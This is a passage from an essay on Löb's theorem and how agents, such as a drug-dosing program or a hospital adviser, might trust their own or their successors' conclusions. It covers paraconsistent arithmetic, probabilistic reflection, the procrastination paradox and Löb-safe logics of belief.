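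Priest prefers to do without modus ponens. Some paraconsistent systems prove every truth of ordinary arithmetic and all instances of □A → A, along with some contradictions. One objection, made in a letter replying to the essay in Inference, is that the proof of this result itself uses modus ponens. Another objection in the letter is that such a system has no ordinary chain of deduction, in which each line follows from earlier ones. A mathematician could answer the first by using classical logic to study a nonclassical system. The second is more serious for the dosing program, which has to reason within the system.

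### An act that succeeds and fails

The agent in the draft performs an act a if it can prove "if a, then G", where G is its goal. In PA⋆, it might also be able to prove "if a, then not-G". A dosing program could then give a drug because it had proved that the patient would survive, even though it had an equally good proof that he would not.

The draft suggested that the agent could respond on realizing that there was a contradiction. One commenter replied that nothing in the formal system does any such realizing, because the agent acts on a proof without looking for one against it. The commenter suggested a stricter condition for acting:

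(a → G) and not-(a → not-G)

The draft's author welcomed this, believing that it required "if a, then G" to be true and not also false, and decided that every paraconsistent agent should use it. The commenter was less confident and suspected that "consistently" is hard to express in a paraconsistent logic.

The truth tables of LP support the commenter's doubt. Suppose "the program gives the drug" is true and not false, but "the patient survives" is both true and false.

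| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| a (the program gives the drug) | true |
| G (the patient survives) | both |
| a → G | both |
| a → not-G | both |
| not-(a → not-G) | both |
| The whole condition | both |

A glut, a sentence that is both true and false, counts as at least true, so it can satisfy the stricter condition. If the program can prove a, G and not-G, it can prove that the condition holds and therefore give the drug.

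No other condition in LP's vocabulary would exclude every glut. If all the basic statements are gluts, then so is every statement built from them with "not", "and", "or" and "if". The program would need a new symbol, such as da Costa's mark for statements that behave consistently, and someone would have to show that general self-trust still holds once the symbol is added.

The stricter condition has another fault. In LP, "not-(a → not-G)" is equivalent to "a and G". The program would therefore have to prove that it will give the drug before it could decide to give it.

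### What a proof of success is worth

Another commenter asked whether there is any class of statements for which a proof in PA⋆ guarantees truth about the ordinary numbers. An earlier system, also called PA*, suggests that even very simple statements would not qualify. Shapiro (2002) obtained it in *Incompleteness and Inconsistency* by adding Priest's semantics to standard arithmetic, and it proves its own soundness.

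Shapiro's system also proves its own Gödel sentence, which is equivalent to "no number encodes a proof of this sentence". Since there is a proof, some number encodes it, so the sentence is false of the ordinary numbers. The sentence is a Π1 statement, like "no patient ever gets a lethal dose". The classical waterfall can trust its own soundness for goals of this kind, but in Shapiro's system, proving such a goal doesn't guarantee that it holds.

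Shapiro argues that anyone who thinks PA* is sound and takes its contradictions at face value must accept that a certain number both is and is not the code of a proof. This is a problem for a parent program that must determine whether its child program has proved that a dose is safe.

The draft's author replied that almost everything of interest in PA⋆ is consistent. That may be true of statements about drugs, and a proof that a dose is safe might usually be reliable if the contradictions arise only from self-reference. But the parent is trying to reason about what its own system can prove, which is where Löb's and Gödel's self-referential sentences come from. It would be risky to assume that contradictions don't arise in this subject, the only one for which the parent needs the new logic.

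A classical system with an axiom asserting its own consistency is inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem, so it would prove every dose safe. PA⋆ presumably would not, which is one advantage, but a parent needs more assurance than that before it hands over its patients.

### Trusting oneself by degrees

An agent could instead assign probabilities to its own conclusions. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though Armstrong did not prove that such agents would trust their successors.

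Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a logic of this kind in 2013. Its central principle is that if an agent's credence in A lies strictly between two numbers x and y, the agent is certain that it does:

if x < P(A) < y, then P(x < P(A) < y) = 1

The agent gives up exact knowledge of its credences. The sentence "the agent's credence in this sentence is below 1/2" shows why. If the agent's credence were below 1/2, it would be certain of that, and so certain that the sentence was true. If its credence were above 1/2, it would be certain that the sentence was false. Its credence must therefore be exactly 1/2. The agent can be sure that its credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it can't be sure whether it is below 1/2.

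This seems a minor drawback, but the logic has another problem, which *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* discusses. Suppose an endless series of agents all want somebody to press a button, no matter when. The first leaves it alone because it trusts the second to make sure that somebody presses it, the second trusts the third in the same way, and so on. Each agent's reasoning looks sound, but they may never press the button. The commenter who asked what a proof in PA⋆ guarantees raised the same paradox, so tolerating contradictions does not avoid it.

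One suggested remedy is to require that sufficiently late actions make little difference to the value of the outcome. Waiting too long then loses value, so somebody has a reason to press the button. The remedy fits many practical goals, but it rules out some moral views, such as the view that a civilization that lasts forever is far better than one that ends, however late the end comes.

### Logics designed to avoid the theorem

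Some logicians change the rules about belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences. One cause is positive introspection, the principle that anyone who believes something also believes that she believes it. It corresponds to the step in Löb's proof from "T proves L" to "T proves that T proves L".

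Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with a weaker rule, that a person believes something only if her beliefs don't rule out that she knows it. This is more realistic, since people often fail to notice what they believe. However, a small weakening may not be enough to avoid Löb's theorem. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) proves that a version of the theorem still holds under some weaker forms of the corresponding condition on provability.

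Blocking Löb's theorem also solves only part of the problem. Ahrenbach keeps both the principle that whatever a person knows is true and the rule that she knows everything the logic proves. Let K be the sentence "she does not know K".

1. If she knew K, it would be true, so she would not know it. Therefore she does not know K.
2. That is what K states, so the logic has proved K.
3. She knows everything the logic proves, so she knows K, which contradicts step 1.

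David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a version of this paradox in 1960, and Priest's essay contains the same argument about provability. The argument does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for humanlike agents must allow self-referential sentences, but the models used to support the claim that the new logics are safe cannot include K.

A logic of belief alone would avoid this contradiction, because false beliefs are possible. But a similar argument shows that if such a logic also included the principle that a person believes all her beliefs are true, she would believe a contradiction, which Ahrenbach's rules forbid. So an agent that gives up positive introspection still cannot have general self-trust.

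### Trusting one's later judgement

Löb's theorem is about formal systems, and a person's moral outlook isn't one. But people also decide in advance to rely on judgements they cannot foresee. The hospital adviser, for example, must decide how far to trust what she will conclude on the ward next month.

A reasoner who tolerates contradiction has good reason not to endorse all her future conclusions, like the woman who accepts 100 moral principles and expects about five to be wrong. If she is about 95 per cent confident in a typical conclusion, she can rely on it in ordinary cases and ask for a second opinion when a mistake would be serious. Most people already trust their own judgement by degrees in this way.

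She can also trust a particular conclusion after checking the reasons for it. This is also consistent with Löb's theorem, since a parent program can accept a child's proof after verifying it, and checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. If the adviser writes down her reasons while on the ward, she and her colleagues can review them in the budget meeting.

However, checking reasoning for errors will not reveal every problem. A child program might prove all its conclusions correctly and still pursue a goal that its parent would reject. Similarly, the adviser may reason well on the ward, but from values she disowns in the meeting. Before she trusts her later judgement, she needs to ask both how carefully she will think and which values will guide her.

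A tolerant logic would not remove this need. With LP she could endorse her conclusions in both places, but the hospital would still not know whether to pay for a £500,000 treatment.

She could also fall into something like the procrastination paradox, putting off reconciling her two rules each month because she trusts herself to do it the next. She would do better to choose a date and ask a colleague to hold her to it.
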